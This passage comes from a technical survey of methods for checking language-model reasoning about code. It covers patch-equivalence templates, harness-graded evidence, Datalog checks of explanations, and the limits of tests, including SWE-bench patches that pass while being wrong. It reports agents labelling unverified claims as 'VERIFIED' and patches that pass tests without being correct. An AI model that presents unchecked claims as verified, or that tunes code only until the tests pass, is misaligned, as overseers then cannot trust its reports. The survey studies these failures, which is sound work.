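For the year 476, Python's built-in function format pads the number to "0476", and the last two characters are "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder after division by 100, which also gives "76". An agent without the template gave this argument and judged the patches equivalent. But the file that contains y() also defines its own function called format:

```
def format(value, format_string):              # line 340
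    df = DateFormat(value)
    return df.format(format_string)
```

Python looks for a name first in the current function, then in the file, and then among its built-in functions. Patch 1 therefore calls Django's format, which expects a date and a pattern in which "d" stands for the day of the month. The year is always a plain number with no day, so the program crashes on 476 and would crash on any other year.

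With the template, the agent found the second definition. The table lists the template's fields in order and what belongs in each for these patches.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Two patches are equivalent if every test in the project's existing suite has the same result, pass or fail, with both. |
| Premises | Patch 1 makes y() return format(year, "04d")[-2:]. Patch 2 makes it return '%02d' % (year % 100). The new test checks years before 1000. |
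| Trace with patch 1 | y() calls the format function at line 340, which looks up the day of 476. Python raises an AttributeError. The test fails. |
| Trace with patch 2 | 476 % 100 is 76, and y() returns "76". The test passes. |
| Comparison | Different outcomes. |
| Edge cases | Only those that existing tests exercise. |
| Counterexample | test_year_before_1000 fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2. |
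| Conclusion | By the definition, the patches are not equivalent. |

An agent that claims equivalence has to replace the counterexample with an explanation of why no existing test could tell the patches apart.

The error became apparent in the trace. A premise that patch 1 "pads the year to four digits" would already contain it, and the template doesn't explicitly require the premises or the trace field to state where format is defined. In the agent's printed answer, the discovery appears under headings for method definitions and framework semantics. The template for patches in the paper's appendix lacks these headings, so someone who copies it may get a trace that simply assumes format is the built-in function.

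### Results with and without the template

Ugare and Chandra first built a deliberately hard set of 170 pairs of patches from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects with tests that show whether a patch works. The two patches in each pair came from different agents. In the equivalent pairs, both patches passed all the tests. In the others, the patches looked alike but only one passed. The table gives the number of correct verdicts by Claude Opus 4.5, calculated from the published percentages.

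| | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equivalent pairs | 78 (78.0%) | 93 (93.0%) |
| 70 non-equivalent pairs | 55 (78.6%) | 58 (82.9%) |
| All 170 pairs | 133 (78.2%) | 151 (88.8%) |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

Of the 18 additional correct verdicts, 15 were on equivalent pairs, where false alarms fell from 22 to 7. False approvals, where the agent called a working and a broken patch equivalent, fell only from 15 to 12, which could easily be chance. The Django example, in which the template prevented a false approval, is therefore not typical of the improvement.

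The agent also took 2.8 times as many steps with the template. Ugare and Chandra did not compare it with an agent made to work equally long without the template, so some of the improvement may come from reading more code.

The second test was closer to practical use. The agent compared 200 patches written by another coding agent, half of them correct, with the developers' own patches for the same bugs. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

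| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the patches | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| One prompt with the patches and the changed files | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Agent without template | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent with template | 91.5 | 93.0 |

Opus made 26 errors without the template and 14 with it. Without the template, letting Opus explore the project was no better than showing it the changed files in a single prompt. The paper doesn't divide these errors into false approvals and false alarms.

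The abstract's claim of consistent improvement on all three of the paper's tasks holds only for Opus. On RubberDuckBench, a set of 15 questions about code in real projects, the template raised Opus's score from 78.3 to 87.0 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5 went from 84.2 to 84.8. The paper's text gives Sonnet's first score as 85.3, which would mean its score fell slightly. Two other models graded the answers against experts' criteria.

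The third task was fault localization, where the agent must name the lines responsible for a failing test. On 90 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, Opus included all the faulty regions in its first five suggestions for 43 bugs with the template and 39 without. With the template, Sonnet's count fell from 28 to 27, and the number of bugs it located with its first suggestion fell from 18 to 15. Ugare and Chandra suggest that a template may add little when a model is already strong. That could explain the results on the code questions, but Sonnet was the weaker model on fault localization and still gained nothing.

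Evidence from program repair is more favourable. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that makes agents work through the code without running it while they locate a bug, repair it and check the repair. On 731 tasks, it raised the share solved by 6.3 to 10.5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with a widely used simple agent. In one task, a method calls eight others, all of which crash on invalid settings. An ordinary agent followed a hint in the bug report and wrote tests for seven. DeskCheck traced the calls and found the eighth. DeskCheck also makes agents list the requirements in the bug report and plan varied test inputs, so tracing alone may not account for the improvement.

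### Equivalent on the existing tests

Ugare and Chandra measure whether an agent can tell that two patches are what they call equivalent modulo tests, meaning that the project's tests pass and fail in the same way with both. This is weaker than semantic equivalence, which they initially ask about, because the patches may still differ on other inputs.

Suppose a third patch for Django returned str(self.data.year)[-2:], the last two characters of the year as written:

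```
year      patch 2      third patch
1979      "79"         "79"
 476      "76"         "76"
   5      "05"         "5"
```

If the tests used only 1979 and 476, patch 2 and the third patch would be equivalent modulo tests, although they print the year 5 differently. An agent that noticed the difference would have to disregard it, because the template limits the analysis to edge cases that the tests exercise.

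The weaker definition lets the verdicts be scored by running the tests. It also suits Ugare and Chandra's purpose, which is to give models feedback in training without setting up and running each project. In both of their experiments, at least one patch in every pair passes all the tests, so the agent is in effect predicting whether the other passes too. A programmer who wants to exchange one patch for another needs more than matching test results. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) calls the tests used to validate SWE-bench patches weak, and introduces a tool that generates further tests to expose patches that pass the existing ones but behave differently from the developers' patches.

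### Skipped cases and unsupported claims

The template is only an instruction in the prompt. No software reads the completed fields, so an agent can write a plausible sentence where the template calls for a trace. Ugare and Chandra say the template acts as a certificate because "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but the result is not a certificate that a program could check.

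Their own analysis of the remaining errors contradicts the claim. On the 170 pairs, the agent often overlooked differences because it had not followed every relevant path or had missed some of a test's conditions. On the 200 patches, it sometimes assumed what a function does without tracing it, despite the instructions. It also guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names when it could not see their source code. In other cases, it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. Other researchers found the same kinds of error in free-form explanations, though the template seems to make them less common.

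On one of the code questions, the template may have made a wrong answer more convincing. The question was whether a Python program needs its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions and correctly found that the directory can be empty even after setup reports success. It concluded with "high" confidence that the check is necessary, but it had not looked at code that runs later, which already catches an empty directory and raises an exception. The template's table of traced functions has a column headed "Behavior (VERIFIED)", and this heading appears whether or not the agent has verified anything.

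Filling in the fields can also correct an answer. One C++ question was about two ways of looking up a value in a table, which differ if the key is missing. Without the template, the agent suggested that the key might be missing. With the template, it had to list every place where the program sets the table or the key, and it found that the table contains all four possible keys and never changes, so the key is never missing.

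Ugare and Chandra scored only the final verdicts on patches, because checking each step would have required experts. They acknowledge that an agent may reach a correct verdict through flawed reasoning. The 88.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the completed traces are true, and nobody knows whether the template reduced wrong steps as much as it reduced wrong verdicts.

Software checks the forms that Hu and colleagues used for memory bugs. In their use-after-free example, the model's false claim that cache_remove releases the entry e has its own line in the form. The software rejects that line because it finds no release of memory in the call. The form did not prevent the mistake, but it made the mistake easy to locate. If the code of a called function is missing, the software gives a warning because it can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

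### Rules that decide when an agent may answer

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, apply such rules while the agent is still working. The model proposes entries for a template one at a time. The harness, which is the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its requests, accepts or refuses each entry, stores the accepted ones and gives every field one of four grades:

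- **Open:** the field has no entry yet.
- **Filled:** the entry contains only prose.
- **Cited:** the entry refers to a file and line that exist.
- **Witnessed:** the harness has run a program and observed the event itself.

The model may propose a verdict at any time, but the harness returns it only if the stored entries meet the requirements for that verdict. Otherwise it gives the model a reason for the refusal, and the model continues. A run that uses up its budget without a permitted verdict counts as wrong.

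One task is to predict, without running any code, whether a patch will pass its tests. For each test in a sample, the model must give an analysis with a citation and record whether the patched code passes. If any outcome is "fail", the harness permits only the verdict "rejected". Approval takes more evidence than rejection, because if every outcome is "pass", the model must also derive the outcome it is least certain of a second time, confirm that each test exists and account for the tests it has not traced.

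These rules might not have caught the error in the Django example. A model that assumed the built-in format could cite the changed line, record "pass" and repeat the assumption in its second derivation. All its references would exist, so the harness could permit the verdict "accepted". He et al. acknowledge that a grade of "cited" does not establish that the claim follows from the cited code. Anyone can reapply the rules to the stored entries without the model, but this confirms only that the entries permit the verdict.

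He et al. compared their method with a plain agent and with the template by Ugare and Chandra. They used 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live and 200 from DeepSWE, two benchmarks whose projects are newer than the models. Half the patches in each set were correct. The table shows the percentage of right predictions.

| Model | Patches from | Plain agent | Template only | Agentic Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
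| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench-Live | 69.5 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| | DeepSWE | 65.5 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench-Live | 54.7 | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| | DeepSWE | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench-Live | 54.7 | 51.6 | 60.9 |
| | DeepSWE | 47.5 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | SWE-bench-Live | 6.2 | 4.7 | 42.7 |
| | DeepSWE | 2.5 | 3.5 | 31.7 |

The large gains from the template did not recur. With the template alone, Opus 4.8 judged one fewer patch correctly on SWE-bench-Live and seven more on DeepSWE, and the other models' results changed by at most four patches. Ugare and Chandra acknowledged that models may have seen SWE-bench problems in training, but argued that this would affect both their conditions equally. The newer projects make such exposure less likely. However, He and colleagues also used different models and did not show the agent the developers' patch, so the cause of the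 difference is unclear. They ran the plain agent and the template only once in each setting, but ran their own method three times.

Agentic Interpretation helped GLM-5 and MiniMax on SWE-bench-Live, where both had been approving nearly every patch. GLM-5 recognised almost three times as many bad patches, with a few more false alarms. On DeepSWE, both models stayed close to the 50 per cent they would get by guessing. Qwen3-Next-80B had rarely reached a verdict, and the rules mainly got it to answer. He and colleagues claim no effect for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench-Live. They attribute part of its improvement on DeepSWE to an extra rule that they wrote with that benchmark in mind and that still needs testing on other data.

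A further experiment tested the template's wording separately from the software around it. GLM-5 had to locate 100 Java bugs, scoring 1 for a bug if its first suggestion hit a faulty region, 1/2 if its second did, and so on. The plain agent averaged 0.323, and adding Ugare and Chandra's template lowered this to 0.240. When the software stored the same template's entries and kept reminding the model which fields were still open, the average rose to 0.600. This change helped much less with predicting test results, where the redesigned template and stricter rules mattered more.

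Only the "witnessed" grade provides a certificate of what the program does. He and colleagues had GLM-5 examine 475 warnings from tools that search code for likely bugs without running it. Each warning said that a program might use a null value. The model wrote small programs to trigger the suspected crashes, and the harness ran them and confirmed 293 of the warnings. The same model with ordinary command-line access confirmed 253. In a separate test on 142 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, the harness confirmed the fault in every faulty program and in none of the repaired ones, even though the model submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired programs. A warning that the harness doesn't confirm may still be a real bug, and confirmation shows only that the crash can happen at that line, since the model's program may call the code in a way that no real user would.

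## Translating explanations into claims that software can check

The harness that He and colleagues built can confirm that a cited line exists, but not that the line supports the claim. Sistla and colleagues wanted software to judge the claims themselves. In their method, a model rewrites an explanation as statements in a formal language, and a checker tests whether the verdict follows from them. A correct explanation has to meet two conditions:

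```
1. the code's behaviour   implies   the claims
2. the claims             imply     the property in question
```

If both conditions hold, the code has the property. Each condition rules out a different error. "Mid is the average of low and high" fails the first, because Java's arithmetic does not guarantee it. "The function tests index < len, so x[index] is inside the buffer" fails the second, because the code does contain the test, but an index of −1 passes it.

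Sistla and colleagues argue for using a model rather than putting the original question to an analysis tool alone, because models are good at picking out the relevant parts of a large project and need no elaborate build set-up. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, also tends to be overcautious.

### Facts and rules in Datalog

The formal language is Datalog. A Datalog program consists of facts, which state that a relation holds between particular things, and rules, which state what follows from them. An engine applies the rules until they yield nothing new. In plain Datalog this always comes to an end, because the rules can only recombine names and numbers that are already there. The paper uses an engine called Soufflé and introduces it with a small program in which the function output should receive only zeros. Here is a version with other variable names and the lines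 in a different order:

```
1  int m = 0;
2  int n = m;
3  output(n);
4  int k = 2;
5  output(k);
```

The model writes one fact per line of code. The rules are the same for every such program, and appear here in words and slightly condensed:

```
facts:   defZero("m", 1)
         copy("n", "m", 2)
         outputFn("n", 3)
         defNonZero("k", 4)
         outputFn("k", 5)

rule 1:  if line l copies y into x, and y was zero at an earlier line,
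         then x is zero at line l
rule 2:  the same for non-zero
rule 3:  if output receives x at line l, and x was non-zero at an
         earlier line, then the program is unsafe
```

The engine derives two things:

```
rule 1:  copy("n", "m", 2), defZero("m", 1), 1 < 2       so defZero("n", 2)
rule 3:  outputFn("k", 5), defNonZero("k", 4), 4 < 5     so unsafe
```

The result is correct, because line 5 passes a 2 to output. But the engine reads only the facts, not the program. If the model had written defZero("k", 4) by mistake, rule 3 would have found no non-zero variable, and the engine would not have derived "unsafe". Leaving out outputFn("k", 5) would have had the same effect.

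The rules can also be wrong. Suppose the program set k back to 0 just before passing it to output. Rule 3 would still report it as unsafe, because the rule doesn't account for a later assignment replacing an earlier one. Both the facts and the rules therefore belong to the trusted base.

### Explanations of uninitialised variables

The first experiment used the agent's 100 explanations of 20 bugs with uninitialised variables. A human expert had judged 88 of the explanations valid. For each explanation, the model filled in missing code, listed the lines involved, and then turned the list into facts using eight permitted relations. An explanation was confirmed only if its facts formed a chain: a variable has no value at one place, its content flows to a second place, and the program uses it there.

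| Translation by | Valid explanations confirmed, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, once | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times, facts pooled | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, once | 27 |

The 36 confirmed explanations covered 13 of the 20 bugs. For the rest, the checker returned "don't know". The main problem was the translation, because the model often left out facts that were plainly in the text.

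Sistla and colleagues say that the checker has perfect precision, meaning that everything it confirms is right. It confirmed none of the 12 faulty explanations, which is consistent with their claim, but the sample is small. A checker that confirmed one faulty explanation in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of confirming none of the 12.

Their reason for the claim is that a "yes" has been verified, which is true only of the second condition. They did not check the first and left it to future work. One of their printed translations shows how much depends on it. These three of its facts, with the file paths shortened, are enough to form a complete chain:

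```
uninitialized("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375)
flow("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375, "sample_ptr", "audio_encoder.cc", 218)
uses("sample_ptr", "audio_encoder.cc", 218)
```

In the second fact, a value passes from one file to another in a single step. If code in between sets the value, the chain is broken, but the checker cannot detect this because it reads neither file. Its "yes" means that the model's output describes an unbroken chain. Perfect precision in the ordinary sense would also require every fact to be true.

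Pooling five translations makes this problem worse. The paper calls pooling sound for practical purposes because it only adds missing facts and the formal checks will catch any inconsistencies. But the condition requires only that a chain exist, so an extra fact can complete a chain and never break one. Pooling therefore gives the model five chances to invent a false link, as well as five chances to supply a true one it had left out.

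### Verdicts on equivalence

Checking equivalence requires more facts, because they have to cover every path through both programs. They record where each program sets and uses its variables, where the values flow, and which condition controls which line. The checker accepts two programs as equivalent if every variable of interest in one has an equivalent at the end of the other. It has no information about what unfamiliar functions do, so it treats foo(a) and bar(a) as different because the names differ.

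The researchers tested 20 pairs of programs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table combines their separate tables of results.

| Truth | Agent's verdict | Checker's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Different | 6 |
| Different | Equivalent | Different | 6 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Different | 3 |
| Equivalent | Different | Different | 2 |

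The agent was wrong about eight pairs, and the checker caught six of these errors. It also confirmed nine correct verdicts and rejected three. (The paper's text once gives 12 confirmed verdicts, but its own table adds up to nine.)

The checker caught six of the eight errors, but a rule that always answered "different" would have caught the same six. The checker answered "different" for 17 of the 20 pairs. Its advantage over the rule is that it correctly answered "equivalent" for the other three.

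The checker caught the error about has_value and IsEmpty only because the functions have different names. It would have rejected the pair even if they had been true opposites. One of the three correct verdicts it rejected was about a switch statement that a programmer had rewritten as a series of if statements. The facts tied each branch of the switch to the line with its label, but no fact tied that line to the variable being tested. In one of the two errors the checker missed, the agent had not looked up a function that only one program calls. Without that function's definition, the checker also answered "different".

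The researchers picked 15 of the 20 pairs because the permitted relations could describe them fully. The checker was right about all 15 and wrong about the other five, so its accuracy on new pairs depends on how often the relations are sufficient, which this experiment cannot measure.

This experiment also didn't translate the agent's explanation. The model received the code that the agent had collected and wrote facts describing it, and the checker derived its own verdict from those facts. A wrong step in the agent's prose would therefore go unnoticed unless it had led the agent to a wrong verdict.

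### How often the facts are wrong

Leaving the first condition unchecked matters little if models rarely misdescribe code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had deepseek-chat predict the output of 135 small Python programs step by step. They extracted 1,257 claims from its reasoning and compared them with the structure of the programs or with recorded runs. None of the 337 claims about structure was wrong. Of the claims about particular runs, 3.0 per cent of the 234 in one collection and 0.4 per cent of the 686 in the other were wrong. The errors included miscounted lengths and loop passes, and several occurred in reasoning that reached the right answer.

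These programs were easy, and the model got nearly every output right. Hu and colleagues found far higher rejection rates on real C functions, but those rates are for whole forms with many claims each, so they can't be compared directly with error rates per claim. Liu and Gao also read the model's answers about 30 pairs of C and C++ functions. They didn't count errors, but they found that its statements about individual lines were almost always correct. Its mistakes were omissions and poor judgments. Checking each stated fact against the code would not find an omission unless the software also had a list of the facts that should be there.

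### Comparing the facts with the code

The system by Hu and colleagues tests part of the first condition for memory bugs. It parses the code, lists the variables and memory operations, and compares them with the model's form. It also requires every recorded change of state to match an operation in the code.

The researchers also ran these checks on the forms with planted errors, which Claude Sonnet 5 had filled in before the errors were added. The table gives the share of planted errors that each check found and the share that GPT-4.1 found in the same forms. The ranges cover five types of bug.

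| What the check looks for | Mostly fixed rules | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing from the form or from the code | 53–68% | 53–75% |
| References to an execution path that the form never declares | 100% | 68–75% |
| Reliance on code that obviously never runs | 44–91% | 20–35% |
| Gaps in the record of what happens to a variable | 59–71% | 10–44% |
| Changes of state that don't fit the operation or its order | 100% | 0–50% |
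| A verdict that contradicts the claims before it | 100% | 86–100% |

The rules wrongly reported an error in at most 5 per cent of cases, compared with up to 16 per cent for GPT-4.1. Mistral Large had a high detection rate but raised false alarms in up to 26 per cent of cases. The rules' perfect scores are partly a result of the test's design, because the planted errors were exactly the kinds the rules look for. The researchers respond that these kinds of error also occur in real forms.

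The rules struggle when two names refer to the same memory:

```
q = p;
free(p);
print(*q);
```

If the form marks p as freed and q as still allocated, the software finds a call that frees p and none that frees q. To detect the conflict, it must also establish that p and q point to the same place, which is easy here but hard when the pointers pass through data structures and other functions. The researchers leave this check to a model, and GPT-4.1 found only 17 to 33 per cent of such planted errors. A model also checks assumptions about code outside the excerpt, and GPT-4.1 found 20 to 47 per cent of the planted errors of that kind.

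A form's rejection is very weak evidence that its verdict is wrong. The software found faulty changes of state in 39 per cent of forms with correct verdicts and 39 per cent of those with wrong ones. The other checks also showed almost no difference between the two groups. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Some of the rejected entries may also have been irrelevant to the verdict.

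The paper's headline claim that its checks expose 87 per cent of the errors model judges miss also needs careful reading. In the results, 87 per cent is the share of cases flagged by the software in which a model judge found nothing wrong. The paper treated the software's flags as the correct answers, and the judge read a free-form explanation instead of the form.

### Facts from analysis tools and recorded runs

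A model can also write only a query and have an analysis tool supply the facts. CodeQL, which Sistla and colleagues suggest for their first condition, extracts facts from source code and answers queries about them. In an example from *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (2026), a model proposed five CodeQL constructs for a query, and three of them did not exist. The system looks up each construct in the documentation and sends the model a correction. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) similarly parses every Datalog program a model writes before running it, and then tests it for common misuses. These steps remove queries that are malformed or break known rules, but a valid query can still differ from what the user meant.

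The absence of an alarm from an analysis tool can also be misleading. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a model writes a small program that prepares the inputs and calls the suspicious code, so that a tool called Eva can analyse it. In one case the model gave the input object the wrong layout. Eva finished normally and raised no alarm at the suspicious operation, but only because its analysis never reached that operation. The system therefore confirms that Eva reached the operation before relying on the absence of an alarm. Similarly, in the small Datalog program, a missing fact about output makes an unsafe program look safe.

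Recorded runs provide facts that are certainly true of those runs. *Veritas* (2026) combines them with static analysis. It takes the flow of data from an analysis tool, has a model reason along it one function at a time, and tests the model's claims by running the program under a debugger. *The Imitation Game* (2026) starts with the run instead, recording a program's intermediate states and turning them into written reasoning for training models. Whether that reasoning is true still depends on how accurately the states are converted into prose.

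A recorded run covers only one input. In the string search, a run with start at 10 and the string "cat" refutes the claim that i never exceeds the length. A run with start at 0 is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

Solvers can check the second condition one step at a time. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a model's general reasoning into logic, ties the premises to the supplied context, and uses a solver to test whether the steps are consistent. The translation may still be wrong. *SymDiag* (2026) looks for such errors by translating each step in two ways and flagging steps where the results conflict. This can catch an error in one translation, but not when both translations misread the step in the same way.

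### Giving the facts to the model instead

Many systems give a model the output of an analysis tool before it answers, and leave the model to weigh it. Liu and Gao tested this on 187 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. For each risky operation, their tool noted which checks protected it and which were missing. Giving deepseek-chat all of these notes, which were true, raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

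False notes had a larger effect, but mainly when they were reassuring. One such note cited line 12 as the check that an index was not negative, but that line contained only the statement "return -1". Deepseek-chat recognised 75 per cent of the vulnerable functions with true notes about the same operations, but 64 per cent with false assurances. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 points. On repaired functions, false alarms raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67 to 79 per cent, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

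Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having the model compare each note with the code in a separate call, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. This comparison still relied on a model's judgment, although for the note about line 12, a simple parser could have established that the line contains no check.

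## What running tests adds

Software can also check a program by running it, without using the explanation. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with an expected result. If binary search returns position 2 when it looks for 30 in [10, 20, 30], the test passes. This establishes only that this version of the code returned 2 for this input on this machine. Neither a wrong step in an explanation nor a reassuring comment can change that fact.

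The expected result and the software that runs the tests and reads their output still have to be right, so both belong to the trusted base. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe early experiments on repairing PHP in which the repaired interpreter helped to check its own test results. In a later study that they review, correcting the software that reads the test logs changed the recorded results of 79 patches, although the patches and the tests stayed the same.

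### A crash that disappeared

The security company Trail of Bits makes Vendetect, a tool that compares two Git repositories (projects with their recorded history) and reports code copied from one to the other. The company's *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a developer who asked Claude for help after Vendetect crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself). Deep recursion can exhaust the memory that Python sets aside for function calls, and the engineer who had written the function months earlier found the diagnosis plausible. Claude rewrote the function as a loop, and the crash disappeared.

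But Vendetect's output was now empty, and its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, were failing. The engineer went back to the original code, reproduced the crash and found the cause within minutes. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization. macOS normally treats such names as identical, so Git reported an error, and Vendetect passed it on in a long technical message that looked like a fault in Vendetect itself. The recursive function was fine, because its inputs never make it call itself more than a few times.

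A program that does nothing would also pass a test that checks only for crashes. The unit tests checked more than that and showed that the patch was wrong, but they did not show why Vendetect had crashed. The engineer learned that only by repeating the original run.

### What a series of passes establishes

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs that a random generator produces. The chance that it passes on all n independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)^n, which can be high even for a faulty program. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a program failing on one input in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests.

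The same formula gives an upper limit for p. We look for the failure rate at which n passes in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so   p ≈ 3/n
```

If a program's failure rate were higher than about 3/n, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all n tests. So after n passes and no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 passes, that limit is about 1 per cent.

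| Runs, all passed | Failure rate is below | Chance that a program failing once in 10,000 runs gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed. Suppose a coding agent writes 100 versions of a program, each failing on 1 per cent of inputs. About five will pass all 300 tests by luck. If the agent submits one of these, its perfect record is no evidence that it is better than the other 95. The same problem arises when an agent keeps revising one program until the tests pass. To get a valid limit, someone has to run the final version on fresh inputs.

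### Inputs that the generator never produces

The limit applies only to inputs from the same generator. Bloch's binary search overflows on some arrays of more than about 1.07 billion elements, and a generator that makes arrays of up to a million elements will never trigger this. After 300 million passes, the limit would be one failure in 100 million. That limit is correct for the small arrays, where the code never overflows, but on an array of two billion elements, every search for a value in the upper half crashes.

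A different generator, one that picked every array length up to Java's limit of about 2^31 equally often and then searched for an element at a random position, would find the bug almost at once. A third of these arrays would have more than 1.43 billion elements, and any search in the upper half of such an array overflows on its second pass. At least one search in six would therefore crash, and 20 tests would expose the bug with a probability of at least 97 per cent. The overflow is rare only among the smaller arrays that people normally test with, because larger ones need so much memory.

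Users may also supply different inputs from the generator's, and an attacker will deliberately look for the ones that fail.

### Properties instead of expected results

Testing a program on thousands of random inputs is easy only if nobody has to work out each expected result by hand. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a condition that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that violates it. Many such tools then simplify the failing input to make the fault easier to find. For binary search, the conditions could be:

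```
r = binarySearch(a, key)
if r >= 0:   a[r] must equal key
if r <  0:   no element of a may equal key
```

The tool can check both conditions by reading through the array, which is slow but simple. It must check both, because a program that always returns −1 always satisfies the first.

Checking even a very weak property can be useful. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, which checks only whether a patched program crashes or misuses memory. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that had passed their original tests but that researchers had labelled wrong. When its developers built it into a repair tool, the tool correctly repaired only one more bug, because it still had to generate a correct patch for each bug.

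The set of properties is an informal specification and can have gaps like any other. A tool that generates only short arrays will still miss the overflow.

### Comparing two programs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It suits questions of equivalence because it doesn't require a list of expected results. For example, x / 2 and x >> 1 differ whenever x is negative and odd. A quarter of all signed 32-bit integers are negative and odd, so ten random inputs have a 94 per cent chance of including one. If the specification permits negative numbers, one such input proves that the two expressions are not equivalent.

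Agreement on any number of inputs doesn't prove the opposite, because the programs may differ on the next one. Trail of Bits asked three models to translate a small C function into Python:

```
int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }     // C
def increment(n): return n + 1             # Python
```

All three gave essentially this translation. The two functions agree on every 32-bit integer except the largest, 2,147,483,647. A million random tests would miss that value more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Testing it wouldn't settle whether the functions are equivalent either, because C leaves the result of the overflow undefined, while Python returns the next number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning. But if callers aren't allowed to pass the largest integer, the functions are equivalent on every permitted input.

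Trying every permitted input proves equivalence, provided the result depends on nothing else. A computer can do this for a function of one 32-bit integer, which has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. For a function of two such integers, testing every pair would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

A difference in behaviour also doesn't show which program is wrong. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, random tests found 16 such differences between the developers' fixes and 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Ten came from patches that were in fact wrong. The other six were false alarms, caused for example by inputs that the program was never meant to accept.

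Waiting for a program to finish has a similar limit. A loop that counts down from a trillion needs nearly three hours at 100 million passes per second, so a test with a one-minute limit will time out even though the loop would have ended. If a program is deterministic and reads no further input, a tool can prove that it never terminates by recording its complete state and finding the same state twice. The loop that gets stuck at i = −5 repeats its state after one pass. But a program whose counter keeps growing never repeats a state, and however long it runs, it may look the same as a slow program that is about to finish.

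### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified has become a large experiment in using tests to judge code written by models. A patch counts as a solution to one of its 500 tasks if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu re-examined 877 such patches from three coding agents and noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 per cent) failed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data, apparently in a way that Django's existing decoding function could not read. A property test that encodes data, decodes it and compares the result with the original would probably have caught this.

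The researchers then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and found 260 patches that behaved differently. One was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a program created a point with real coordinates using the option evaluate=False. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever a program used that option. This removed the error for the point (1, 2), but SymPy then also accepted a point with the imaginary coordinate i.

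The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were right. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the bug report didn't specify which behaviour the developers wanted. From this sample, they estimate that 11 per cent of all the passing patches were wrong, counting none of the undecided ones as wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the figure would be about 31 per cent.

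*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests. The model wrote tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach, then invented plausible wrong patches and wrote more tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20 per cent) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the existing tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. An earlier project that added tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches researchers find depends heavily on how thorough their tests are.

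Some of these rejections are debatable. One Django task was to pass a database password to another program. The original tests used only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues added a test with a number as the password, and 25 patches failed it because, unlike the developers' fix, they didn't convert the number to text. These patches are wrong only if such passwords are allowed, and Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention them. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a clearer weakness in the tests for a Django fix that required changes to two functions, escape() and urlize(). The developers' tests check only the change to escape(), so a patch that leaves out the change to urlize() still passes.

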